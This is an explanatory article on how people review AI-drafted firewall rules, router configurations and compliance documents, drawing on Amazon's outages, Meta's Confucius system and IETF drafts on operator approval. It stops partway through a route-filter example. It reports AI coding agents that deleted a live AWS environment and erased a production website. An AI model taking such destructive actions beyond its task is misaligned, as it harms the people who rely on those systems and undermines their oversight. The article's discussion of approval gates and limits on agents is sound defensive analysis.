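# Human review of AI-drafted network configurations, security settings and compliance documents

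## What reviewers and approvers do, and how the work is organised

In human review of AI-drafted work, people check and approve configurations, policies, code and documents whose first version an AI system wrote, wholly or mostly, before an organisation relies on them. A router configuration sets where traffic goes on a network. A firewall configuration sets which traffic may cross from one network to another, and an access policy sets which people and programs may open which data. A company uses compliance documents to show an auditor or a customer that it keeps its security rules. Organisations checked all of these long before AI could write any of them, and AI drafts now go through the same processes.

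### One firewall port, from request to record

Suppose a retailer wants a new reporting server to read sales figures from a database that also holds customers' card details. A firewall between the two machines blocks any traffic that nobody has expressly allowed. The database accepts connections on port 5432 (a port is a number that usually identifies one service on a machine), so someone has to allow the reporting server, and no other machine, to connect to that port.

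The retailer must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which covers companies that store or handle card details. The analyst who wants the figures files a request describing the change and the reason for it. The retailer must also document the security impact, get an authorised person's approval, test the change, and have a way to return to a secure state if it fails.

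A network engineer drafts the rule, a single line that allows traffic from the reporting server's address to the database's address on port 5432. An automated check, which applies fixed rules, confirms that the firewall will accept the line, and then a colleague reads it. If the draft let in the whole office network instead of the one server, it would still pass the automated check. The reports would also run at the first attempt, because the reporting server is on the office network. Someone would have to compare the rule with the request to find the fault.

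A firewall change needs approval before anyone makes it. The PCI Security Standards Council advises that the approver should know enough to understand the impact and be independent of the people who manage the configuration. The engineer then applies the rule and verifies that it works and has not weakened security elsewhere. Finally, the engineer updates the network diagram and adds the port to a list of allowed ports, with its business need and approval. An assessor can later pick a recent change and trace it back to these records. At least once every six months, the retailer must also review the firewall's rules and remove those that no longer have a business reason, such as a rule that keeps a port open for a reporting server that has since been switched off.

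### Three kinds of review

"Review" covers several jobs in this story, and people who say that a human reviewed something often leave out which one they mean.

| | Who does it | What they look for | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer review** | A colleague of similar standing who did not make the draft | Mistakes, and whether the change does what its author claims | Having read the draft and found it sound |
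| **Senior review** | A more experienced person whose approval the work needs before use | Whether the change belongs in the system, what it could break, who will maintain it | The decision to let it in |
| **Domain sign-off** | Someone qualified in the subject, such as a security assessor | Whether the result meets the requirements of that subject | The result |

For the retailer's port, the peer reviewer should catch the overly wide address range. A senior reviewer might find nothing wrong with the corrected rule and still refuse it, because the reports could run just as well from a nightly copy with the card numbers removed. A security officer giving domain sign-off worries that the reporting server may itself fall under the payment-card rules once it can reach card data.

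Google has long separated the peer reviewer's job from the senior reviewer's. Nearly every code change there needs another engineer to confirm that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims. It also needs approval from an "owner" of that part of the codebase, often a technical lead, who considers maintenance and can leave line-by-line checking to the peer. A third approval, from someone Google has certified in the programming language, covers style and consistency. An author who is an owner and holds the certificate needs only one colleague's approval, while an intern submitting the same change needs approval from an owner with the certificate. In most reviews one person fills all three roles, so three recorded approvals may come from a single reader.

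The Aerospace Corporation's *CM-3(4)*, a guidance page for builders of space systems, gives an example of domain sign-off. One engineer proposes a patch to flight software. A different official, often from mission assurance, must sign off on its security impact before anyone packages it for upload to the spacecraft, but doesn't need to be able to write the patch.

### Separation of duties, gates and pull requests

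All these arrangements rely on separation of duties, the rule that the person who makes a change may not be the only one who approves it. The rule is usually meant to prevent fraud. *Security and Privacy Controls*, the catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the aim is to make it harder to abuse access without collusion. For selected systems, the catalogue also includes a stricter form, dual authorisation, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. Both are accountable for it, and organisations may rotate the pairs to reduce the risk of collusion.

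The sensible reading of this rule is that an engineer who submits an AI-written draft counts as its maker, and a second person still has to approve it. If an engineer asks an AI system for a firewall rule, reads the answer and approves it, two parties have in a sense looked at it. But NIST has accountable individuals in mind, and an AI system cannot be accountable for anything.

An approval gate enforces the rule by blocking a change in the workflow until a named person approves it. NIST describes software that notifies the approvers, flags overdue requests, and prohibits the change until the approvals arrive. A gate of this kind can guarantee that somebody clicked "approve", but not that they read the draft, so it does not prevent over-reliance (accepting an AI draft without enough checking to notice when it is wrong).

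Organisations usually review changes to anything they keep as files through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the system holds for review before merging it into the shared copy. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The author submits the changes, and either the author or a tool picks the reviewers. The reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises, until the reviewers accept or reject the result. The comments stay attached to the change, which is important later for auditors and researchers.

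### How much review a change gets

No organisation can give every change the full treatment. Change control is the procedure by which an organisation requests, assesses, approves, makes and records changes to running systems, and it usually starts by sorting them. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, an American university's guide for its own IT staff, has the common scheme:

- **Routine changes** (the trade calls them "standard") are low-risk and follow a documented procedure that someone approved in advance. Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams*, a software company's guide, has the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one.
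- **Normal changes** go through assessment and authorisation each time. The retailer's port is one of these.
- **Emergency changes** have to happen as soon as possible, for instance to end a major incident, and leave little time for ordinary review.

Within the normal class, organisations sort changes into risk tiers by how much harm an error could do, and each tier gets a set level of review. Metro State's *Change Management*, an accompanying guide, has three tiers, called minor, significant and major. A board of advisers may advise on a high-impact change, while a colleague's review or an automated test may be enough for a smaller one. Lower tiers get less human attention, so whoever assigns the tier greatly affects how closely people check the change.

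Advance approval of routine changes makes sense because the procedure is the same every time. Atlassian reports that some companies can automate as many as 70% of these changes. The case for advance approval is weaker when an AI system writes a new configuration for each request, because two identical requests may produce different drafts. The router swap stays routine if the AI system only fills in the blanks of an approved template. If it writes the whole file, there is a fair case for treating the swap as a normal change, which needs its own approval.

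The harm an error could do depends partly on its blast radius, meaning how many systems or users it would affect. In a conference talk on releasing software, Schaevitz (2017) estimated the harm from a bad change roughly as the number of affected users multiplied by the severity of the disruption, minus an allowance for the users' attitude to risk. A faulty firewall rule that cuts off every till in a shop would stop perhaps 30 tills if it were applied at one branch, and 12,000 if it were applied at 400 such branches at once.

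Engineers therefore use staged rollout, applying a change to a small part of a system first and extending it only if nothing goes wrong. The first part is often called a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on the method, also covers configuration. Its examples of changes that can bring a service down include a change to DNS, the system that turns names like example.com into network addresses. Staging works well against faults that cause visible problems, but much less well against the over-wide port, which breaks nothing and draws no complaints at any stage. The reviewer is still the main defence against that kind of fault.

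### What changes when AI writes the draft

Code review served several purposes before AI was involved. It finds defects, and Newman and colleagues also list improving the code, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership. Google's engineers care more about making sure that other people will understand the code later than about catching errors, because code is read many more times than it is written. Review also leaves a history, so someone who finds a strange line years later can look up the discussion in which it was approved.

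Much of this depends on an author who has thought about the change and can answer questions about it, and an AI draft may not have one. AI drafts take so little effort to produce that there can soon be more of them than reviewers have time to examine properly. They read smoothly whether or not they are right. The engineer who submits a draft may only have skimmed it, which makes the reviewer the first person to read it closely.

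Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 others there in the summer of 2026. They asked developers whose careers began before AI-assisted coding what had changed over time. Of these, 49% said that authors who could not explain or justify a change had become more common, while 26% said they had become less common. Similarly, 40% said subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common. But the written descriptions that accompany changes had apparently improved, since 47% saw fewer that lacked the necessary context and 20% saw more.

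Those two answers together suggest that reviewers can no longer rely on a clear description as decent evidence that the author understood the change, as they once could. But these are recollections from one company, and not all of them support this reading. Developers split almost evenly on whether they now more often lack the author's reasoning that they need for a good review.

In the interviews, one developer described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but introduced a fault in how nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Another developer kept finding additions that nobody had requested, and when he or she asked the authors whether they had meant to include them, the answer was often no. In a firewall configuration, the equivalent would be an unrequested second open port with a comment giving monitoring as its purpose.

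Reviewers also can no longer rely on who submitted the work to decide how closely to check it. They used to read a trusted colleague's work more lightly than a newcomer's, which was a reasonable use of limited attention. One interviewee now checks every pull request as closely as an intern's code, because a colleague may not have written the draft, so their good record is little guide to its quality.

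### Why so much of the evidence comes from code

Code review is unusually easy to study because software teams have reviewed one another's work through pull requests for years, and the tools record who proposed each change, who commented and what happened next. Newman and colleagues could draw a random sample of 50,000 people who had commented on a change in the previous six weeks, but nobody keeps a comparable list of people who read security policies.

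The findings carry over fairly well to network configurations if the organisation keeps them as files. Schultz and Beye (2025), two architects at the network equipment maker Cisco, describe this approach in their presentation *Transforming network operations with Closed-Loop Automation using AI Insights*. Engineers store configurations and templates in a shared repository, where a second person reviews each small change. Automated tests run, the change goes to a staging environment and then to the live network, and the repository keeps a log for troubleshooting and audit. Somebody reviewing a firewall rule in such a system does nearly the same job as somebody reviewing a program, using nearly the same screen. The findings carry over less well to settings that an administrator changes by clicking through a web page, because there may be no proposed text for a colleague to read beforehand.

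Network engineers have the advantage of tools that show, before a change goes live, which machines it would allow to reach which others. But there is little direct evidence about AI drafting network configurations. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI in network and IT operations published up to August 2026. They found comparatively strong evidence where AI systems read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence as the systems came closer to changing configurations. They also warn that a network-checking tool may have proved itself over many years without anyone having shown that it works as a safeguard on an AI system's changes.

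The parallel with code review is weakest for compliance documents. A program can fail its tests and a firewall rule can fail a simulation, but no test of the text can show whether the sentence "we review our firewall rules every six months" is true. The reviewer has to check the records of those reviews. Findings from code about hurried or over-trusting readers probably apply to these documents too, but findings about automated tests and staged rollout mostly do not, because a false statement in an audit report can remain there for months without breaking anything.

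## Amazon: senior approval and two-person review after outages

In the spring of 2026, Amazon became a much-cited example of a company adding human review after trouble with AI tools. Amazon denies both claims in the usual account, that AI-written code broke its online shop and that it then made senior engineers approve all such code from junior colleagues. The reported causes were mostly permissions, bad advice and a skipped approval process, although AI tools were involved in at least two of the outages.

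### December 2025: a coding agent with too much access

Four people told the Financial Times that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. By the four people's account, which GeekWire summarised, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro can act on live systems as well as write code, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole set-up in which the service ran. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervening.

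Amazon responded in a public statement on 20 February 2026. It confirmed an interruption to Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions and said that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job). A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that AWS also said Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. That request goes to the engineer who gave Kiro the task, so it does not involve a second person, as separation of duties would.

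The Financial Times had reported a second AI-related outage. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible, since the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. Amazon is right that any tool, or a person typing commands, could misuse a role that is too broad, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live service to repair it. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, argued in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) that human operators know what they should not do, whereas an AI system will use whatever access it has to reach its goal. If so, a role that has been too broad for years without causing trouble can become dangerous once an agent starts using it.

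*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar incident involving the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who was updating a website with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the tool could not distinguish which systems were real, and it erased the live site along with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent, which he had allowed to make and carry out the changes from start to finish.

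### March 2026: two outages and a briefing note

On 2 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon began to see wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was one of the triggers.

Three days later Amazon's shop failed for about six hours, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. According to the documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Somebody had made a change to the live systems without following the formal process for documenting and approving it.

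Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the systems behind Amazon's shop, used part of a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to discuss the outages. The briefing note, which the Financial Times obtained, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that Treadwell had acknowledged that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

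Amazon said in a second statement that month that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not date the incident, but it was probably the one on 2 March, since the internal documents mention Q in connection with that incident.

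Managers may have deleted the cause because it embarrassed a company that sells AI coding tools, or because the draft overstated it. Amazon could help settle which by publishing its incident records. It told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it supplied no data (the statement is reproduced in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*).

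Whichever explanation is right, Amazon lost more than fifty times as many orders in the 5 March outage as in the one on 2 March, and the reported cause of the 5 March outage did not involve AI. Someone changed the live shop without going through the approval process, and nothing blocked the change.

### The controls that Amazon announced or reportedly adopted

The first control was a response to the December interruption. Amazon said that AWS had introduced mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The phrase could mean that a colleague approves an engineer's access once, when the engineer first gets it, or that a colleague approves each use of it, which would be a much stronger control.

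Whether Amazon requires senior review of AI-assisted changes is disputed. The Financial Times reported that Treadwell, in an email about the 10 March meeting, announced that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any such change. Amazon told Fortune that no such requirement exists, and in its March statement denied that it had "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". Commentators have often missed the denial. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a business-school commentary, treats the extra senior reviews as fact and recommends something similar to other companies. The only public evidence is a newspaper's account of internal messages and an on-the-record denial, which is not enough to cite the rule as established practice at Amazon.

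The evidence is better for the 90-day "code safety reset", which Business Insider reported from internal documents. It applied to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. According to The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*, Amazon chose systems with repeated incidents that had affected orders, and added the new measures to its existing policies. Treadwell called the measures temporary and described their purpose as "controlled friction".

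Under the reset, an engineer had to get two people to review a change before making it. The rule depended on which system the change would affect, regardless of the author's seniority or whether AI had helped. This may be how Amazon can deny having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools while adding a second reviewer for everyone who changes a critical system. The February denial was similarly narrow, since it was true of AWS but not of the whole company.

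Engineers also had to use an internal tool for documenting and approving changes, which Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* identifies as Modeled Change Management. A separate automated check applied Amazon's central reliability rules. Directors and vice-presidents had to carry out audits, but there is little public detail about what they looked at or what they could do if they found a team breaking the rules.

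### Which control would have stopped which outage

Amazon has not published an analysis of this kind, so the answers below are inferences from the reported causes. They ignore which part of the company each rule covered. The reset applied to retail systems, so it would not have protected Cost Explorer.

| Control | December: an agent deletes a live environment | 2 March: an engineer follows advice from an outdated wiki | 5 March: a damaging change skips the approval process |
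|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer review for production access** | Probably, if a peer approves each use | Unlikely, since access was not the problem | Only if a peer approves each use |
| **Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes** | Only if it covers an agent's live actions | Perhaps, if the engineer mentions the AI advice | No, as far as anyone has reported |
| **Two-person review** | Only if it covers an agent's live actions | Perhaps, if a reviewer knows the wiki is wrong | Yes, if nobody can go round it |
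| **Mandatory approval tool** | Yes, if the agent has to use it too | Not without a well-informed approver | Yes, if software enforces it |
| **Director and vice-president audits** | No | No | Not on the day |

Whoever made the 5 March change did not use Amazon's existing process for documenting and approving changes, and adding another reviewer to that process does not stop people from skipping it. The change otherwise looks like the easiest one for a second person to stop. That person would not have needed to understand every line, and asking what would happen to the shop if the change went wrong might have been enough.

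An approval gate in the deployment software, with two other people as the approvers, would have worked. The reports describe Amazon's tool as mandatory, which could mean a gate of this kind or only an instruction to staff. The difference matters because an instruction relies on the person making the change to remember it on a busy day. Even a gate usually needs an emergency route for urgent repairs, and someone in a hurry may be tempted to use it for ordinary work. A director who audits a month of emergency changes might notice a team that makes one every afternoon, but by then the changes are already live.

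Automated checks can also limit the harm when one operator can change many systems at once. A fixed rule could reject any configuration that would reach more than a set number of systems in one step, regardless of the operator's seniority. The reported senior sign-off rule would not have applied to the 5 March change, since no report connects that change with AI.

The 2 March case is harder. Suppose an old wiki page says that delivery estimates come from a certain table, but the team moved the data a year ago. An AI assistant repeats what the page says, and an engineer makes a change based on it. A careful colleague might check the change against the same page and find that they agree, but someone who remembers the move would catch the error at once. This is the best argument for senior review in the case, because long experience with a system is what a junior or mid-level reviewer most often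 lacks.

But a rule about AI-assisted changes might not have brought that person in. The engineer may have read the assistant's answer and then written the change by hand, and would have had to decide whether that counted as AI assistance. Two-person review on critical systems avoids this question because it applies to every change. For this fault, correcting the wiki would take less work than either measure. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

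In December there may have been no draft to review. By the employees' account, the agent was acting directly on a live system, so a review of pull requests would not have caught the deletion. The most direct remedy is a narrower role that does not allow deletion. Failing that, the agent could be required to submit its plan for another person to approve, and a proposal to delete a live environment would be hard to miss. A colleague who had approved only the engineer's access would have been much less likely to catch the problem. The permissions were broader than expected, which suggests that the people involved misunderstood what the role allowed, and the colleague could easily have made the same mistake.

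### The load on senior engineers

Senior engineers are scarce, and Amazon was cutting jobs when the reports of extra review came out. It had laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objected that requiring senior engineers to sign off would add to the workload of a greatly reduced team. The objection is reasonable, but the layoff totals do not show how many experienced engineers left. Roytburg says the October cuts mostly affected middle managers.

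Some evidence suggests that AI-drafted work already takes up senior engineers' time. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. The survey asked about fixing AI output, not approving a colleague's change, so it supports the objection only indirectly. An anonymous Amazon engineer warned Nolan that people can come to depend on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common, senior approvers will have more to check, and each approval will take longer.

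The review workload depends on which rule a company picks. Suppose a team of eight has two senior engineers, and everyone submits five AI-assisted changes a week. If the two seniors must approve everything from the other six, each has 15 changes to read. If every change needs two reviewers of any rank, the team has 80 reviews to do instead of 30, but only ten per person if they are shared equally. If AI doubled the team's output, each senior would have 30 approvals a week under the first rule, and everyone would have 20 reviews under the second. Two-person review therefore takes more of the team's time, while senior approval concentrates the work on the people who are hardest to replace. In practice the reviews would not be shared equally, because colleagues tend to ask whoever knows the system best.

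Waiting for approval can also delay a product. Swami Sivasubramanian, who runs the AWS division that builds AI agents, told GeekWire in June that he keeps track of which decisions need his approval even when travelling. At his teams' pace, a wait of four or five days can add as much as 10% to the time a product takes to ship.

Amazon argued that the reset would cause only temporary friction and would affect only the most important systems. The limit to important systems is persuasive, because making engineers wait for a second reviewer is worthwhile when one change can lose 6.3 million orders. But it does not fully answer the objection about scarce staff, because critical systems are also the ones that few people understand well enough to review.

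The promise that the friction would be temporary is less convincing. The amount of AI-drafted work was not going to fall after 90 days, and Amazon had given no sign that it would hire more reviewers. A temporary rule makes sense if something else replaces it, and Treadwell did write that Amazon would invest in "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards". Deterministic safeguards are automated checks, and agentic ones use AI. Whether the reset was a sound plan or only a pause depends largely on whether Amazon delivered those safeguards.

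### After the 90 days

The 90 days ran out around 8 June 2026, counting from the meeting on 10 March. There seems to be no public account of whether Amazon then dropped the two-person rule, extended it or made it permanent. Amazon also does not appear to have published how many serious incidents the 335 systems had before, during and after the reset, which would show whether the extra review helped.

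Amazon's later statements only roughly indicate its direction. In the June interview, GeekWire reported that Amazon was moving testing to the moment of coding so that agents could check their own work before it reached production. This resembles the durable safeguards Treadwell promised, although Sivasubramanian works in AWS and the reset was in retail. Earlier testing would help with ordinary coding mistakes, but it would not have helped much in March, because an agent that relies on an outdated wiki may write its tests on the same false assumption, and someone who skips the approval process can also skip the tests.

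Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) in July that the ability to review code well had become more important than ever. He said someone still has to catch the model's mistakes, especially in regulated industries, where a company cannot use AI as an excuse to the regulator.

In October Amazon revised its description of what it expects from software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) reproduces the memo sent to staff. In it, Amazon tells engineers to start using AI in their daily work as soon as possible, and says it would rather judge them by long-term results than by how much AI they use. Amazon also admits that some teams had been counting code changes and reviews, and calls such measures deeply flawed, though it adds that measures of AI use still correlate well with results. Counting reviews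 gives reviewers a reason to approve quickly, because an hour spent approving ten changes looks better on that measure than an hour spent finding one bad permission.

Meanwhile, Amazon kept cutting jobs. *Amazon retail division hit by job cuts* (James, 2026) reported that the company cut hundreds of jobs in its stores division in October. *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reported hundreds more in December, across retail and human resources. It is unclear how many of these people were engineers, or whether any had been reviewing changes to the 335 systems.

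## Network configuration: Meta's system and the proposals for operator approval

Amazon's faulty changes took down an online shop and a page that showed customers their spending. A faulty change to a network can take down everything that runs over it, sometimes including the connection engineers would use to repair it. Companies and researchers are starting to let AI systems draft configurations for routers and for switches, which connect machines within one network. They usually plan to have a person review each draft before it is applied to a live device. The value of that review depends on how much the person can tell from reading the draft, and with routers that is often less than one would hope.

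### Why a valid line can be wrong

Changing one router's configuration can affect what another router does. For example, a router in Leeds might attach a label to certain routes, and a router in London might drop any route with that label. If someone deletes the line that attaches the label, the London router starts letting those routes through. Its own configuration hasn't changed, so the engineers in London have nothing to review. The reviewer in Leeds sees one deleted line, with nothing to show that the London router relied on it.

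Networks also have many settings. Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025) estimated in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* that a simple switch has more than 150, so even a network of eight switches has over 1,000. A data centre may have tens of thousands of devices.

Large networks often mix equipment from several manufacturers, and similar instructions can mean different things in each manufacturer's configuration language. Lin and colleagues give the example of a path that may use only links that engineers have labelled with certain colours. On Juniper's routers, an instruction to include red and green accepts a link with either colour, but Cisco's version requires both. An AI system that translates Juniper's instructions into Cisco's line by line could produce a file that the Cisco router accepts but that rules out most of the links the engineer wanted to use.

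Finally, a correct configuration line can become wrong within days if someone moves a cable or gives an address to another machine. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found that the quality of an AI-drafted configuration depended heavily on whether the system had first retrieved the right facts about the network. A reviewer who reads only the draft cannot see which facts the system retrieved.

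### Confucius, from request to plan

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built a framework called Confucius for network management. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first reported use of several cooperating AI agents on a network the size of Meta's. "Intent-driven" means an engineer states the result they want and the system works out the steps.

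Confucius represents those steps as a directed acyclic graph, a set of tasks joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier task. A task can start only when all the tasks that point to it have finished. For a request to add a link between two data centres, the first task might be to search for free ports at both ends. The next might be to draft the two configurations, which need those port numbers, followed by tasks to test them together and prepare the change for deployment.

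The agents use Meta's existing management tools instead of relying on a language model's built-in knowledge. They also use retrieval, in which the system looks up stored material and gives it to the model along with the request. For critical operations, Confucius is integrated with Meta's existing network validation methods, and it also has its own validation framework to prevent regressions (new faults in things that used to work).

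People take part through standard building blocks for exchanges between a person and a model, presumably so that each team doesn't have to invent its own. The graph suits this arrangement well because a designer can make the task that changes the network wait for both a passed test and a person's answer.

By the time of the paper, Confucius had been in operation for two years and had more than 60 applications. This is good evidence that engineers at Meta find such a system worth using, but weak evidence about how well review works, because an application that only looks up the state of a link counts the same as one that drafts a change to it. To assess review, we would need to know how many faulty drafts the validation tools stopped, how many of the rest people stopped, and how many reached the network.

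Three people who worked on Confucius also wrote the Lin paper, which describes a much smaller system that combines automated checks with user review. The user makes a request in plain language. The agent looks up the current state of the network, checks with the user that it has understood the request, and may ask for missing details. A language model then writes the configuration in YANG, a structured format that isn't tied to one manufacturer. An automated verifier tests the configuration, and if it fails, the agent tries again. Then the user reviews the result. Software without AI can translate the YANG version into each manufacturer's language, which avoids the problem with the coloured links.

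The user does the last check in this sequence, which is odd because Lin and colleagues want to open up network management to people without training in it. Someone who needs an AI system to write a configuration will probably struggle to find a fault in one. Users can confirm that the system has understood what they want, which is valuable, but it is not peer review. Lin and colleagues tested how well part of the system translated 200 requests of a kind common on campus networks, and found it about as accurate as an older program trained for that job. The test did not measure how well users spot the system's mistakes.

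### A proposal for operator approval

Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a process in which a professional network operator does the review. Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

An operator starts an agent for one task, such as responding to an attack that floods a customer's website with traffic. The system collects measurements from the network, adds an explanation of each field, and passes them to the agent. The agent drafts a filtering rule, with its reasons and a confidence score that might run from 0 to 100.

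The draft must then pass two automated checks before anyone reads it. The first tests whether the configuration is valid in form. The second tests whether the agent is allowed to do what it proposes, based on the list of permitted operations for its account. Each agent has its own account. If the draft fails either check, the agent gets feedback and tries again.

Cui and colleagues call the next step the operator audit. The operator checks that the rule serves its purpose, follows regulations and company policy, and does not open a security hole. They can approve, reject, modify or defer it. In the flooding example, the operator may know that some of the addresses the rule would block belong to a customer with a special arrangement, which the measurements don't show. After approval, the existing management system applies the rule, and the audit log records the decision and the command that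 finally ran.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this might not work. One of their research questions is how to make human review "a meaningful control step rather than a procedural confirmation". As a partial answer, they propose giving operators more information, such as how fresh the data is, which services the change would affect, and what would probably happen if nobody acted. This should help with a draft based on old measurements, because the operator can see their age. It should help less when the agent has misunderstood a local policy, because the agent's explanation will rest on the same misunderstanding, and its confidence may be just as high. Cui and colleagues say that confidence scores alone are not enough.

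They don't specify when a change should need a second approval. In their diagram, the same operator starts the agent and audits its output. Under separation of duties, someone else should do the audit.

The audit log, like any approval gate, shows only that somebody approved the draft. An organisation could test whether its operators read the drafts by occasionally adding faulty but harmless ones to the queue and counting how many the operators reject.

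### Acting without approval each time

By contrast, the Internet-Draft *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026) covers systems that detect a fault on a router and repair it without asking anyone to approve the particular repair. Smith and Palin work at Arrcus, a networking company.

The language model still cannot change anything itself. It receives a description of the fault and returns a proposal, which ordinary software checks against fixed rules before applying it. The developers write a catalogue of possible actions, and the operator chooses which ones the system may take on its own. A person therefore approves each kind of action in advance, much as organisations approve routine changes.

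The fixed rules limit each action to one thing, such as one connection to a neighbouring router, and set a default limit of five actions an hour. The system must save the old settings before a change, take new measurements afterwards, and undo the change if it hasn't helped. It must leave a problem alone if the repair takes several dependent steps, or if several critical alarms suggest that the network is already rearranging itself. If it cannot reach a human through any channel, it may only monitor the network. A person can stop the system at any moment without being asked to confirm.

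Smith and Palin also forbid such a system from changing routing policies at all, because a mistake there could cut engineers off from the device. Someone who follows both drafts would therefore let an AI system reset a stuck connection on its own, but would have a person review any change to the rules about which routes a network accepts. This seems sensible because a reset is easy to judge by its result, while a routing rule can be wrong for months before it causes a problem.

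Neither document is a standard. Both are Internet-Drafts, which the IETF warns people to cite only as "work in progress". Cui and colleagues submitted theirs as individuals, and it expires on 2 January 2027. A research group had taken on an earlier version, *A Framework for LLM-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which has expired. The expiry dates on Smith and Palin's draft, in August and September 2026, have also passed. A company can borrow ideas from either draft, but it can't then tell an auditor that it complies with an IETF standard.

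### Separate authority to propose and to commit

Both drafts separate the power to propose a change from the power to commit it, or make it live. Some routers already work this way for human engineers, who edit a separate copy of the configuration and then enter a "commit" command to put it into effect. On other routers, each line takes effect as soon as someone enters it.

With an AI system, the separation has to be enforced through accounts and passwords. The system's account can read the network's state and open a pull request. Only the deployment software can log in to the routers, and it accepts only versions that the right person has approved. Telling the AI system to wait for approval is a much weaker safeguard, because the system could still act if it misread or ignored the instruction. The approval also has to apply to an exact text, and any later edit should cancel it. Otherwise,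 the AI system could revise its draft after a colleague has approved it, and a version nobody approved could be deployed.

Bilal and colleagues describe a ladder of authority on which each rung lists the read-only tools, the tools that can make changes, and the gates that the system cannot bypass. A system on a middle rung may draft a change request but not apply it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, separate what a system can infer, what it can verify, and what it has permission to execute. They argue that language models have mostly improved the first. Better drafts deserve more attention from reviewers, but they are a poor reason to give a model direct access to the router.

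### Comparing the network before and after

A network simulation can show a reviewer some of what isn't visible in a draft. Batfish, an open-source tool that Cui and colleagues mention, reads the configuration files of all the devices and computes which routes each would hold and where traffic would go, without touching the live network. An engineer can load the current and proposed configurations as two snapshots and check which connections would work in only one of them.

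In the Leeds example, the comparison would list the routes that the London router was about to let through. The reviewer could then judge a short list of effects instead of guessing them from a deleted line.

The result depends on the accuracy of the model and the choice of questions. Batfish works from configuration files and whatever the engineer provides about the outside world, so it will not predict that a valid file will crash a router's software. Cui and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could call such a tool while drafting a configuration, which should improve the draft. For approval, it would be safer if the deployment process ran the comparison again and showed the operator its output directly, since the agent might choose the wrong question or summarise the results wrongly.

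### One route filter, four checks

A small internet provider takes on a customer with the address block 203.0.113.0/24. The "/24" means the first 24 of an address's 32 binary digits are fixed, which leaves 256 addresses. The customer's router will announce this block, also called a prefix, through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. The provider wants a filter that accepts that announcement and rejects any others from the customer.

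In a widely used configuration language, the first line below does this. An AI system drafts the second.

```
ip prefix-list CUSTOMER-IN permit 203.0.113.0/24
ip prefix-list CUSTOMER-IN permit 203.0.113.0/24 le 32
```

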